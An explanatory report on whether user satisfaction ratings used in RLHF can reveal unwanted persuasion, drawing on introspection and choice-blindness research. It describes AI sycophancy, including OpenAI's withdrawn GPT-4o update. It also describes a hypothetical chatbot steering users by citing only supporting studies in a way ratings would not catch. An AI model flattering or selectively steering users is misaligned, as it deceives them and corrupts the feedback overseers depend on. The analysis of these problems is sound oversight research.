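# Can people tell when they have been persuaded? Self-report, satisfaction ratings and the oversight of AI

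## What do user ratings measure, and what would it take to report being persuaded?

Companies that build conversational AI systems ask people what they think of the answers. Users of ChatGPT or Claude can press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a reply, and they occasionally see a pop-up survey about how the session is going. Contractors compare pairs of replies. Developers use the results to train new models and to decide whether a model is good enough to release. The best-known training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a model to produce answers that a second model predicts people will prefer.

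Conversations with these systems also change people's minds. Someone who asks about a medical treatment, a tax proposal or a quarrel with a sister may come away with a different opinion, and often that is why they asked. The problem is changes that the person would not have wanted, caused by flattery, one-sided evidence or a false claim. If users notice such a change and mark the answer down, their ratings can serve as an oversight signal, meaning information that the people responsible for a system use to judge whether it behaves acceptably. But the ratings may count in the system's favour when users do not notice.

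### Who gives feedback, and what developers do with it

RLHF has traditionally relied on comparisons made by paid workers. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on the method, Lambert describes how a worker reads a conversation, sees two possible replies and picks the better one. An early Anthropic interface offered eight grades of preference and no option for a tie, but the training process kept only the winner. AI companies mostly buy this work from specialist vendors, under detailed written instructions, and a smaller contract costs about $500,000. The worker judges only which reply is better, so the winner may still be wrong. Lambert also lists as unsettled whether the person who wrote the prompt should judge the replies, because prompt-writers may favour answers that agree with them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, states that workers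 on data platforms still select preferred answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour.

Ordinary users sometimes make the same kind of comparison, when ChatGPT shows them two replies side by side. More often, they can give a single reply a thumbs up or down right after it appears. This rating is optional and carries one bit of information. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company added thumbs data to the reward signals used in training when it prepared an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model. Before launch it also ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new model while staff compared thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of accuracy or useful criticism.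 The company's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), describes thumbs ratings as one of the ways it teaches models to apply its written principles.

According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company does not train on commercial customers' chats by default, but it may train on a chat that a customer reports through the thumbs button. This policy covers the text of the chat and does not specify whether the rating itself is used as a reward.

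*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply, which they do for about one reply in a thousand. Hearts cluster in companionable chats, recommendations and personal writing, and people often leave one to end a conversation warmly. The team chose hearts over thumbs up partly because hearts better predicted whether users would return. When the share of hearts in a user's first-day feedback was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs up. Han and colleagues call the heart a practical proxy and do not claim to optimise true satisfaction. The link with returning users is fair evidence that hearts reflect liking, but it does not show whether those users received sound advice.

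Satisfaction surveys cover a whole session. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, occasionally shows the prompt "How is Claude doing this session?" According to Anthropic's *Data usage* page, answering records only the rating, which the company treats as a product metric and cannot use to train its models. In this report, "satisfaction-based feedback" means thumbs, hearts, comparisons and surveys, which all record how much somebody liked something.

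Developers now supplement this feedback heavily. Anthropic has a long document setting out the values and conduct it wants from Claude, and OpenAI has a counterpart called the Model Spec. When Anthropic presented a new version of its document in January 2026, it said that Claude uses the text to generate training data, including the rankings of possible responses that paid workers produce in classic RLHF. Developers also use AI models to judge test results. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic (2026) ran about 4,100 simulated sessions and had another model review them for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, including flattery. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) introduced a set of test scenarios meant to cover as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible, and stressed that different behaviours often need different training techniques.

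Outsiders can't easily tell how much human approval still counts in training. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study of Claude conversations, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) write that training has moved well beyond human feedback alone but such feedback still plays a central role. Two of the study's four authors are Anthropic researchers. Lambert notes that the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

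### How comparisons become a score

A company cannot ask people to judge each of the millions of answers that a chatbot produces during training. Instead, it uses a stock of human judgements to train a separate model, called a reward model, to score any answer. The company then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score higher.

For comparisons, the usual link between choices and numbers is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of his course on RLHF, calls it the backbone of reward modelling. Write r(A) for the score of answer A and r(B) for the score of answer B. Then

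P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ converts any gap in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. If A scores one point more than B, the probability that a person chooses A is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%, and a gap of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices.

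The formula uses only the gap between two answers' scores, so adding ten points to every score would leave the predictions unchanged. A reward model built purely on comparisons therefore has no fixed score below which an answer counts as unacceptable. Feedback buttons need a slightly different method because there is no pair to compare. Han and colleagues trained a model on a million replies, each with up to ten turns of the preceding conversation, to estimate the probability that a user would leave a heart.

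Neither procedure records why somebody preferred an answer. If a true explanation and a false one are equally convincing and win equally often against the same competing answers, the data give the reward model no reason to score them differently. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) identify three assumptions behind RLHF: that people hold a preference about the answers, that the rating task captures it, and that combining many people's responses recovers the true signal. They dispute how often the first two hold. Even when all three hold, the ratings measure people's preference for an answer well but don't report how reading it affected them.

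### Satisfaction, reported influence and measured influence

It helps to distinguish three quantities. Satisfaction is how much a person liked an answer or a conversation. Reported influence is how much, if at all, the person says the exchange changed their view or choice. Measured influence is an experiment's estimate of how much the exchange actually changed it.

Statisticians write this last quantity with two hypothetical outcomes. Let Y(1) be a person's attitude after the exchange, and Y(0) the attitude that the same person would hold at the same moment had the exchange never happened. The influence is

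Y(1) − Y(0).

Nobody can observe the same person's opinion both with and without a conversation, so experimenters use random assignment to estimate the conversation's influence. For example, they might randomly assign half of a thousand volunteers to discuss rent control with a chatbot and the other half to discuss recipes, then ask everyone to rate their support for rent control from 0 to 100. If the average is 58 in the rent control group and 50 in the recipe group, the estimated influence is 8 points, because chance alone decided who discussed which topic. This estimate is an average. It could mean that everyone in the rent control group moved by 8 points, or that half of them moved by 16 and the rest stayed put, and the experiment does not show which volunteers moved.

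Influence in this sense is also different from change over time. A volunteer's support may rise from 50 to 60 during a week of news about evictions without the chatbot having influenced her, if she would have reached 60 anyway. The chatbot may also have strongly influenced a volunteer whose support stayed at 50, if the week's news would otherwise have lowered it to 40. He would truthfully report that his opinion had not changed.

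So how much a user likes a conversation, how much she says it influenced her and how much her opinion actually changed can all differ. One user may love the conversation and say it had no effect on her, though her opinion shifted by 8 points. Another may dislike the chatbot and shift just as far. A third may say it changed her mind when she was already coming to the same conclusion.

### What an accurate report requires

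Suppose someone asks one of the volunteers directly, after the rent-control conversation, whether it changed her mind. She has to get through several steps to answer correctly.

1. She must know what she thinks now. This is easy for a settled conviction and harder for a topic she had barely considered until somebody asked.
2. She must recall what she thought before. Unless she wrote it down, her only source is memory, consulted after the new view is in place.
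3. She must attribute the difference to the right cause. Even a perfect memory supplies only her earlier attitude, which is a stand-in for Y(0). She never experienced the week without the conversation, so she has to infer how it would have gone. She also has to separate the chatbot's part from that of the news, her friends and her own reflection.
4. She must be willing to say so. Admitting that a machine talked her round may be embarrassing, and denying it may seem rude to whoever is running the study.

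If people managed each of the four steps in this chain 80% of the time, and success at one step had no bearing on the next, only about 41% would complete all four. The 80% figure is invented for illustration, and real steps are surely not independent. People can also make the opposite error and sincerely report an influence that never occurred.

Chatbot users can rate a reply with a thumbs up or down, but nobody asks them whether it changed their minds. For a thumbs down to register unwanted persuasion, a user must notice the influence, regard it as a fault in the answer, mind it more than she values the rest of the answer, and bother to press the button. The rarity of hearts at Meta suggests that most people seldom press such buttons. A user might give a thumbs up whether she kept her view, changed it and was grateful, or changed it without realising. The rating also applies to only one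 reply, whereas a view may shift over weeks of conversations, none of which stands out. OpenAI conceded a related point in its first statement on GPT-4o, saying it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and had not fully allowed for the way people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve.

### Good reasons and hidden steering

The grateful user may be right. People consult doctors, teachers and well-informed friends to have their minds changed, and an assistant that never changed anyone's opinion would be of little use. A developer who tried to reduce Y(1) − Y(0) to zero would have to stop the system from correcting users' mistakes.

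Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate persuasion by the means used. Claude may share evidence, give demonstrations, offer well-reasoned arguments, and appeal to emotion or self-interest when the appeal is accurate and relevant. The document defines manipulation as an attempt to influence beliefs or actions by illegitimate means that bypass a person's rational agency, and deception as an attempt to create false beliefs that people have not consented to and would not consent to if they understood what was happening. It applies a similar test to reliance on the assistant, which is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection.

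Sharma and colleagues consider an exchange with an AI harmful to the extent that it leaves people with inaccurate beliefs, value judgements that are not authentically theirs, or actions out of line with their values. They do not consider a change in behaviour or deference to an AI harmful in itself. Their example is a resident deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the site is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there. It might pressure her, without her noticing, into believing that economic needs should override environmental protection. Or she might keep her accurate beliefs and her own values but, short of time, have the assistant write her public comment and send the planning office a text that misstates her position. In that last case a survey of her attitudes would show no influence, so experiments need to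 measure what people do as well as what they think.

The two approaches can give different results. An honest argument based on an honest mistake passes Anthropic's test of means but still leaves a false belief behind, while a trick can lead someone to the truth. Both approaches rely on the person's own informed judgement, which provides a workable distinction: people have changed their minds for good reasons if they would still accept the change after learning how it came about, and have been steered illegitimately if they would reject it. If the rent-control volunteer learned that the chatbot had described three studies out of twelve, chosen because they all supported the same conclusion, she would probably want her old opinion back, or at least a look at the other nine.

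This test is imperfect. A proud person may resent a good argument, and someone whose values have shifted under pressure may later approve of the pressure. The test also requires knowledge that users rarely have. An experiment can measure the volunteer's 8-point shift, but the size of the shift doesn't show whether it came from sound evidence or an invented statistic. She could report the shift accurately and still not know that nine studies were missing, because nothing in the conversation mentioned them.

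## Can people say what caused their own judgements?

When a volunteer reports that a chatbot changed her mind about rent control, she is saying what caused her new opinion. Psychologists have disagreed for half a century about how well people can identify such causes. Much of the argument goes back to Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), which reviewed experiments in which people explained their own judgements wrongly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements, and that their explanations are mostly plausible guesses.

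### Stockings and detergent

In the paper's best-known experiment, researchers posing as consumer surveyors asked 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When interviewers asked about it, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered, usually with a look suggesting that they found the question absurd. In a companion study, 378 people judged four different nightgowns and also favoured the one on the right.

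In another experiment, 81 male students memorised a list of word pairs, some of which were meant to bring a particular word to mind later. A student who had learned "ocean-moon", for example, might be more likely to say "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of students giving the target word doubled, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave one as the reason for an answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

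The question was hard to answer. About half of the students who gave a target word after learning the cue would have given it anyway, and a student who said "Tide" had no obvious way of telling whether he was one of them. When experimenters asked specifically about the cues, around a third of the students agreed that the cues had probably affected them. For each target word, Nisbett and Wilson divided the number of students who reported an influence by the estimated number whose answer the cue had changed. The result ranged from 0 to 244%. For some words, nobody reported an influence even though the cue had probably affected some students. For others, many more students reported an influence than the cue had probably affected.

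People also said they were influenced by things that had no effect on them. The researchers gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby, and left a description of the baby's messy crib out of some copies. The cut made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the extract. But 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the emotional impact, and students who had not read it predicted that it would have.

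### What an onlooker would guess

If people gave the same answer whether or not they had read the description, both groups might have been drawing on general ideas about what makes a story sad. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this in an experiment. Women read a long file on an applicant for a counselling job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five facts: whether the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, had been in a serious car accident, and would meet the reader later. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and then said how each fact had influenced each rating. Observers who never saw the file guessed how facts of this kind would influence their own judgements.

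The actual effects were the differences between the groups who read different versions. The table shows correlations, which run from −1 (complete opposition) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (complete agreement).

| Rating of the applicant | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
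| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers knew what had shaped their view of the applicant's intelligence, but observers did just as well, and the observers' guesses had a correlation of 0.98 with the actual effects. Both groups did badly on the other three ratings. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a stricter standard, under which people show that they are aware of a cause only if they report it more accurately than an observer who has only heard the situation described.

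They accepted that people know the products of their thinking, such as what they feel, what they are attending to, what they plan and how they rate something. But they argued that people cannot observe the process that led from a stimulus to a response, and instead infer it from common-sense theories about what usually causes what. These theories are often right. If a stranger walks up and hits someone, the victim will correctly explain why he dislikes the stranger, and so would any passer-by.

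Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had picked situations where they expected people to be wrong. They added that their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

### Sincere but wrong

Psychologists use the word confabulation for a sincere but false explanation of one's own choice or attitude. Doctors also use it for a symptom of some brain injuries and memory disorders, in which patients sincerely describe events that never happened. A patient who spent yesterday on the ward might recall a trip to the seaside. A healthy person who confabulates remembers what she chose and when, but is wrong about why. Her explanation is usually sensible, so nobody has much reason to doubt it.

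Confabulation also differs from lying, because the speaker does not intend to deceive. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that some shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, which would be ordinary concealment. An anonymous questionnaire could reduce such concealment, but it would not correct the answer of a shopper who sincerely believed that she had picked the best stockings.

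Explanations of this kind don't feel like guesses. Nisbett and Wilson thought one reason was a lack of feedback. An insomniac who blames stress can always find some stress in his life, and if he sleeps well during his most stressful week, he can decide that the stress must have exhausted him. They also suggested that people have so much private knowledge, such as knowledge of their memories and sensations, that they easily mistake it for knowledge of how their minds work.

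The psychologist Emily Pronin later named this misplaced confidence the introspection illusion. In her account, people rely heavily on introspection to assess themselves and discount their own behaviour, but they do not trust other people's introspection in the same way. A manager may decide she is unbiased because she finds no wish to be unfair in her own thoughts, yet judge a colleague by whom he promotes. This helps to explain the bias blind spot, the tendency to see bias mainly in others. In experiments, people who were given detailed reports of other people's introspection still treated those reports as unreliable and their own introspection as reliable. A chatbot user who finds no sign in her thoughts that flattery swayed her may feel equally sure that it did not, whether or not it did.

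### Did the experiments ask a fair question?

Smith and Miller replied in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson had stated their thesis so that no result could refute it, and had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report. They also objected that the paper defined causes in a way that made them impossible for participants to observe. In the detergent experiment, for instance, the influence is a difference between students who learned a cue and students who did not, and each student was in only one group. When Smith and Miller reanalysed the job-applicant data, they found clear evidence that the readers did have access to their own mental processes. The original correlations were fragile because each one compared averages for only five facts, so a single fact could change it a lot.

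The objection about causes is fair to the participants, but it gives little reassurance to anyone who wants to detect persuasion from users' reports. Measured influence is the same kind of difference. If students can't reasonably be expected to know such a difference, neither can chatbot users.

*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) proposed a theory of when to believe what people say about their own thinking. Whatever a person attends to passes through short-term memory, which holds it for seconds. She can report it accurately while it is there, and less completely later, by retrieving it from long-term memory. If she never attended to it, she can only infer it. An investigator should therefore ask about one particular occasion, either while the person is thinking or immediately afterwards. Many of the experiments in the 1977 review did not meet these conditions. Experimenters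 asked too late, asked people to generalise or to imagine different circumstances, or supplied so much background that people could answer without consulting their memories.

Ericsson and Simon used the same theory to reinterpret a 1931 study. Norman Maier had asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When they got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging, and they soon thought of attaching a weight to make a pendulum. Just under a third mentioned his hint afterwards, including everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step. Those who didn't mention it said the solution had come to them all at once, which left few intermediate thoughts to remember.

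People can be extremely accurate about rules they are consciously applying. In a card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite, participants put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. This is strong evidence against dismissing everything people say about their thinking. But it doesn't show that people can report an influence they never noticed, and Ericsson and Simon's theory predicts that they can't.

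Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, set four requirements for a good test of awareness. Embarrassment or a wish to please the experimenter should not distort the answers. The questions should concern information that drove the decision, and should be asked during the decision or as soon as possible afterwards. The test should give people the same cues they had when they decided.

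By these standards, shoppers in the stockings study were asked about the wrong thing. They mostly looked at the pairs from left to right. Suppose each shopper compared every pair with the one before and switched if the new pair seemed no worse. With identical stockings, that rule leads to the pair on the far right. A shopper who said she had chosen on quality would be describing her rule correctly, and position would matter only because it set the order of viewing. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views one flat a day and takes the one seen on Thursday. It would be odd to say that the day of the week unconsciously influenced that choice. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article about the same study, similarly argues that sceptics have tested introspection on the causes of a decision process, when its proper target is the process itself.

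This is a good defence of the shoppers' honesty and perhaps of their introspection. But they still formed a false belief about identical stockings and did not know that the order of viewing had produced it. A shopkeeper who understood the effect could use it to sell whatever he put on the right, and his customers' explanations would not reveal what he had done.

Other critics attacked the experiments in which people reported influences that did not exist. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argued that participants may have been responding to cues about what the experimenter expected. If a researcher asks a student how the messy crib affected her, she might reasonably assume that it was supposed to affect her. Nisbett and Wilson had accepted this possibility, and Wilson conceded in 2002 that the 1977 claims went too far.

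The wider dispute remains open. Newell and Shanks reviewed research on decisions and found little convincing evidence of unconscious influences. In *Better tests of consciousness are needed*, Ogilvie and Carruthers (2014) welcomed their advice on method but thought scepticism about unconscious processes was unwarranted. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) remarked that the 1977 paper was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness studies, yet no experimental research programme was continuing its work. They secretly swapped people's choices and tested whether people noticed.

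### When people do know their reasons

Much better evidence now exists for one common kind of decision, in which people weigh several features of each option. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had online volunteers make 100 choices between pairs of rental homes. A table listed nine features of each home, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In another version, people chose between real films. Afterwards, the volunteers reported how much each feature had mattered to their choices.

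In the standard model of such choices, a person multiplies each feature's value x by the weight w that she gives it, and adds up the results:

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

Suppose somebody cares only about size, with a weight of 0.75, and the kitchen, with a weight of 0.20. A home that scores 0.8 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen is worth 0.60 + 0.04 = 0.64 to her. A smaller home with a better kitchen, scoring 0.5 and 0.9, is worth 0.375 + 0.18 = 0.555, so she should take the larger one. From each person's 100 choices, the researchers could estimate the weights that best explained them. They also allowed for shortcuts, such as choosing by a single feature. Only 40% of these volunteers used the full weighted sum, although researchers in the 1970s and 1980s had assumed that everybody did.

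The reported weights matched the fitted ones well. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in a second and 0.57 for films. About half of the people choosing homes had used a single feature, which is easy to report, but the average correlations for the others were still 0.75 and 0.82. People were worse at describing their method. Between 35% and 47% correctly identified the combination of shortcuts they had used, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

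Morris and colleagues also ran the comparison that Nisbett and Wilson had based their case on. They showed new participants all of another person's choices and paid them according to how accurately they described that person's weights. The choosers had not been paid for accuracy. The observers' average correlations were still lower than the choosers', by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. This result contradicts the claim that people know no more about their reasons than an onlooker does, though some of the choosers' advantage might come from memories of earlier decisions. It also surprised specialists. The team described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three of them predicted 0.80 or more.

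Professionals also have some of this insight, but less. In research that Newell and Shanks describe, family doctors made prescribing decisions about 130 imaginary patients. Ten months later, they looked at 12 charts, each showing how much weight a different doctor had given to factors such as age and cholesterol, and picked the three that seemed most like their own. Their picks included their own chart 48% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

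The people choosing homes could see everything that might matter in a table, and nobody was trying to steer them. Morris and colleagues suggest a follow-up that would come much closer to the problem of unwanted persuasion, in which subtle visual cues alter how people choose and researchers test whether they can report the change. They also found that the accuracy of people's reports ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and that questionnaires about self-insight did not predict it. A developer therefore couldn't identify the reliable reporters by asking users how well they know themselves.

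### Which conditions hold for someone rating a chatbot?

Nisbett and Wilson and their critics largely agree that people explain their judgements most accurately when the cause was noticeable and seems a plausible reason for the judgement, when they are asked straight away about something specific, and when they chose deliberately.

Thumbs buttons are well timed, because users can press them while a reply is still fresh in their minds. Session surveys are less well timed, and a user whose opinion has gradually changed over a month may no longer remember most of what the chatbot told her.

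Users can easily see a refusal, an answer in the wrong language or code that does not run, so a thumbs down on such a reply probably has the obvious cause. Unwanted persuasion, however, often works through the kinds of causes that Nisbett and Wilson expected people to miss. These include the order in which things appear and events that did not happen. A chatbot's failure to mention nine of the twelve studies on rent control would be an example of the second. Nisbett and Wilson also expected people to overlook small causes of large effects, and a compliment in the first line of a reply may seem too trivial to have changed anyone's view of a tax proposal.

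A developer could add a specific question to the feedback buttons, such as "Did this reply change your view?" But Ericsson and Simon's theory implies that users could only infer the answer, because they have no memory of how they would have thought without the reply. They could more easily say which points in the reply they had found convincing. That would show what they had noticed and accepted, but not what they would have thought otherwise.

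Ordinary users seldom deliberate over a rating, but the paid workers who compare replies do, and they follow written instructions about what to look for. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report their reasons fairly accurately when their training specifies how to weigh the evidence. But in a 1972 study of 13 professional stockbrokers, the correlation between the weights they said they used and the weights they actually used was only 0.34.

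A careful worker can probably say that she preferred one reply because it was clearer or more accurate. But she has to judge a reply's accuracy for herself, while the people choosing homes could read the quality of each kitchen from a table. If a confident tone makes a false statement seem true, she will choose that reply because she thinks it is accurate, and say so. She may be describing her reasoning correctly, like the shopper who chose her stockings on quality.

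## Do people notice when their recorded choice is swapped?

The stockings study could not prove that any particular shopper had given a false reason, because some might have picked the same pair wherever it was placed. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to test individuals. The researchers asked people to choose between two photographs, secretly handed them the one they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Anyone who gave a reason was explaining a choice they had not made. The researchers called the effect choice blindness, which means failing to notice that a choice or answer presented as your own is not the one you gave.

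### The card trick with faces

In each of 15 rounds, an experimenter held up photographs of two women, and the participant pointed to the face he or she found more attractive. The experimenter then laid the photographs face down and slid what appeared to be the chosen one across the table. In six of the rounds, the participant looked at it and explained the choice. In three of those six, the experimenter had hidden a picture of the other woman behind each photograph. He slid the hidden picture across while his sleeve covered the original, so the participant received the face he or she had not chosen. The study had 120 participants. Some had two seconds to compare the faces, some five, and the rest took as long as they liked.

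The researchers counted a swap as noticed on the spot if the participant gave any sign of it, such as saying that the faces had changed places or that something had gone wrong. Afterwards they interviewed everyone, starting with broad questions about the experiment and ending by explaining the trick in full. Participants who then said they had noticed something like it could look through their pictures and pick out the swapped ones. To avoid missing anyone, the researchers accepted a correct pick even from people who also picked out pictures that had not been swapped.

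Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and at most 26% when all the measures of detection were combined. They noticed somewhat more when they had unlimited time, but no more when the two women looked very different. If the interviewers had stopped after asking whether anything had seemed odd, they would have recorded only one further detection. An open-ended question in a user survey could fail in the same way, because people may not mention a vague suspicion or may become suspicious only once somebody describes the trick.

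Participants explained the swapped choices with as much confidence, emotion and detail as the real ones. Some explanations fitted only the swapped picture, such as praise for dark hair from someone who had chosen a blonde woman. These are clear cases of confabulation, since dark hair cannot have been the reason for the original choice. Other explanations fitted only the original choice, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the swapped picture looked solemn. Before revealing the trick, the interviewers asked people who had shown no suspicion whether they would notice such a swap. Among those who had missed every swap, 84% said they would.

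### Swapping moral and political opinions

People may lose track of a quick choice between two strangers' faces because it matters little to them. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried a similar trick on moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 statements from 1 (complete disagreement) to 9 (complete agreement). About half rated general principles, and the rest rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should be free to monitor email to combat crime and terrorism.

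The first page of the survey had a slip of paper lightly glued to it. When the participant turned the page, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed reversed versions of some of the statements. The experimenter then asked each participant to explain their answers to two of the reversed statements. Someone who had firmly agreed that email monitoring should be forbidden would turn back and see that they had apparently firmly agreed it should be permitted.

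Participants corrected 44% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed issues, counting suspicions they mentioned only afterwards. But 69% of them accepted at least one of their two reversals. People were more likely to notice when a strong view was reversed, though they still missed nearly a third of the reversals of the most extreme ratings. Those who objected said they must have misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. Three judges read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original ratings. All three agreed that 53% of the participants had argued for the opposite of their original position at least once. The experimenters explained the trick straight away and did not ask for the ratings again, so nobody knows whether any of these opinions would have changed.

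Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, measured a later effect of swapping answers, near the end of Sweden's 2010 election campaign. Voters marked their voting intention on a 100 mm line between the two coalitions, then rated 12 policies on which the coalitions disagreed, such as a higher petrol tax. For 113 voters, the experimenter secretly filled in a second copy that favoured the opposing side and stuck it over the original. Another 47 kept their own answers. The experimenter altered an average of 6.8 answers per person and discussed about four of them with each voter. Voters corrected 22% of the altered answers they discussed. Voter and experimenter then added up which coalition the answers favoured. In the altered group, 92% accepted a total that contradicted their original position.

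When they marked the line again, voters with altered answers had moved an average of 15.9 mm towards the side that their new total favoured, while the others had moved 1.7 mm. The paper's headline figure is that 48% of the voters with altered answers were willing to consider changing coalition, but that includes 12% who were undecided both before and after. Only 10% switched sides, while 19% became undecided and 6% stopped being undecided.

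Shortly before the 2016 American election, Strandberg, Olson and colleagues (2020), in *Depolarizing American voters*, asked people to compare Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on 12 traits, such as courage and experience. They then altered ratings to make people look more moderate than they were. In New York, 69 people received altered paper surveys and corrected 12% of the altered ratings they had to explain. When the experimenter told them that most of their ratings were "open-minded", 94% justified that description of themselves. In an online version, 405 people reviewed five altered ratings each and corrected 41%. Clinton and Trump supporters corrected almost exactly the same number.

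The researchers suggested several reasons why people noticed swaps more often online. Websites often lose or garble data, which does not normally happen to answers written on paper. The online participants were also told to check their answers and did not have to defend them aloud. These differences make it risky to apply a detection rate from one setting to another.

### How long the change lasts

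In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tested whether people keep an opinion that they have wrongly accepted as their own. They ran the same experiment twice, with 140 and then 232 people, most of them young adults. Participants used a tablet to rate their agreement with 12 policy statements on a scale from 0 to 100. The software then moved two of their answers to the other side of the scale, and the experimenter went over those two and two unaltered answers with them. All participants read out each answer and said what it implied, and half also explained their reasons. Everyone answered the same questions again on paper a few minutes later, and once more after about a week.

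Participants accepted about half of the altered answers. The table shows how far those opinions then moved from the original answer towards the altered one, on the 100-point scale. The estimates combine both experiments.

| What participants did with the altered answer | Movement after a few minutes | Movement after a week |
|---|---|---|
| Read it out | 20 | 10 |
| Read it out and explained it | 30 | 20 |

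A week later, 41% of the altered answers that participants had accepted in the first experiment, and 47% in the second, were still on the opposite side of the scale from the participant's original answer. Only 12% and 17% of unaltered answers had moved to the opposite side.

These figures leave out every alteration that people corrected, and people tended to correct changes to the opinions they held most confidently. A fairer test compares all the altered answers with all the unaltered ones, because the software chose at random which to alter. In that comparison, the alterations had moved opinions after a few minutes by about 13 points in the first experiment and 12 in the second. After a week, the shifts were about 5 and 7 points. These effects are still striking because each came from a single false mark on a screen, with no argument for the new position.

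The evidence that explaining an answer strengthens the change is weaker. When people accepted an altered answer, those who gave reasons for it moved about ten points further than those who didn't. But people who gave reasons also corrected slightly more of the alterations, so the two sets of accepted answers may not be comparable. Across all the altered answers, including the corrected ones, giving reasons added only about three points, which could be chance. People who talked for longer about an accepted answer didn't change more.

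### Why a false record can change a real opinion

Strandberg and colleagues drew on self-perception theory, which the psychologist Daryl Bem developed in the 1960s. It holds that people partly work out their own attitudes as they would work out someone else's, by observing behaviour. A participant who sees her own mark beside a statement has good evidence of what she thinks. When the question comes up again, she has two records to draw on, her memory of the original answer and the altered mark, and she may settle somewhere between them. If w is the weight that she gives to the original, then

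new answer = w × original answer + (1 − w) × altered answer.

If people gave equal weight to their original answer and the altered one, someone who first answered 80 and then saw 30 would next answer 55. The average change after a few minutes was roughly what equal weighting would produce. A week later, answers had moved partway back, perhaps because people's memory of the altered answer had faded, or because their other opinions, their friends and the news they follow had influenced them.

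Someone who has just argued that email monitoring would prevent attacks may also recall that argument later and find it convincing, even if she had never thought of it before. She may also want to stay consistent with a position she has defended in front of another person. The experiments did not separate these possibilities.

False records can also change what people say they saw. Stille, Norin and Sikström (2017), in *Self-delivered misinformation*, showed 54 people a film of a kidnapping, secretly altered some of their answers about it, and asked them to justify the altered answers. Most participants didn't notice the alterations, and most of those who missed them later changed their account of the film to match. Few people changed their account of details that the experimenters had left alone. Those who adopted the alterations apparently treated the answers they thought they had given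 as evidence about the crime.

People can miss a swap without being foolish. Answers on a survey form do not normally change after someone marks them, so a person who sees an answer marked on her form is usually right to assume that she chose it.

### Voters who did not move

*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, by Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), repeated the Swedish voter experiment before Argentina's 2015 presidential election, with a different outcome. In Buenos Aires, 56 people took the paper version and noticed 40% of the altered answers they discussed. As in Sweden, the experimenters showed them a total that favoured the candidate they opposed. None of those who initially supported a candidate changed their minds.

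Another 3,106 people completed an online version, in which the software altered two answers for each of the 2,472 people in the main group. Participants let 55% of these altered answers stand. They then read on the website that an algorithm had placed them closer to the candidate they did not intend to vote for. Afterwards, 5% of the main group and 3.9% of the comparison group changed their voting intention, a difference that could be due to chance.

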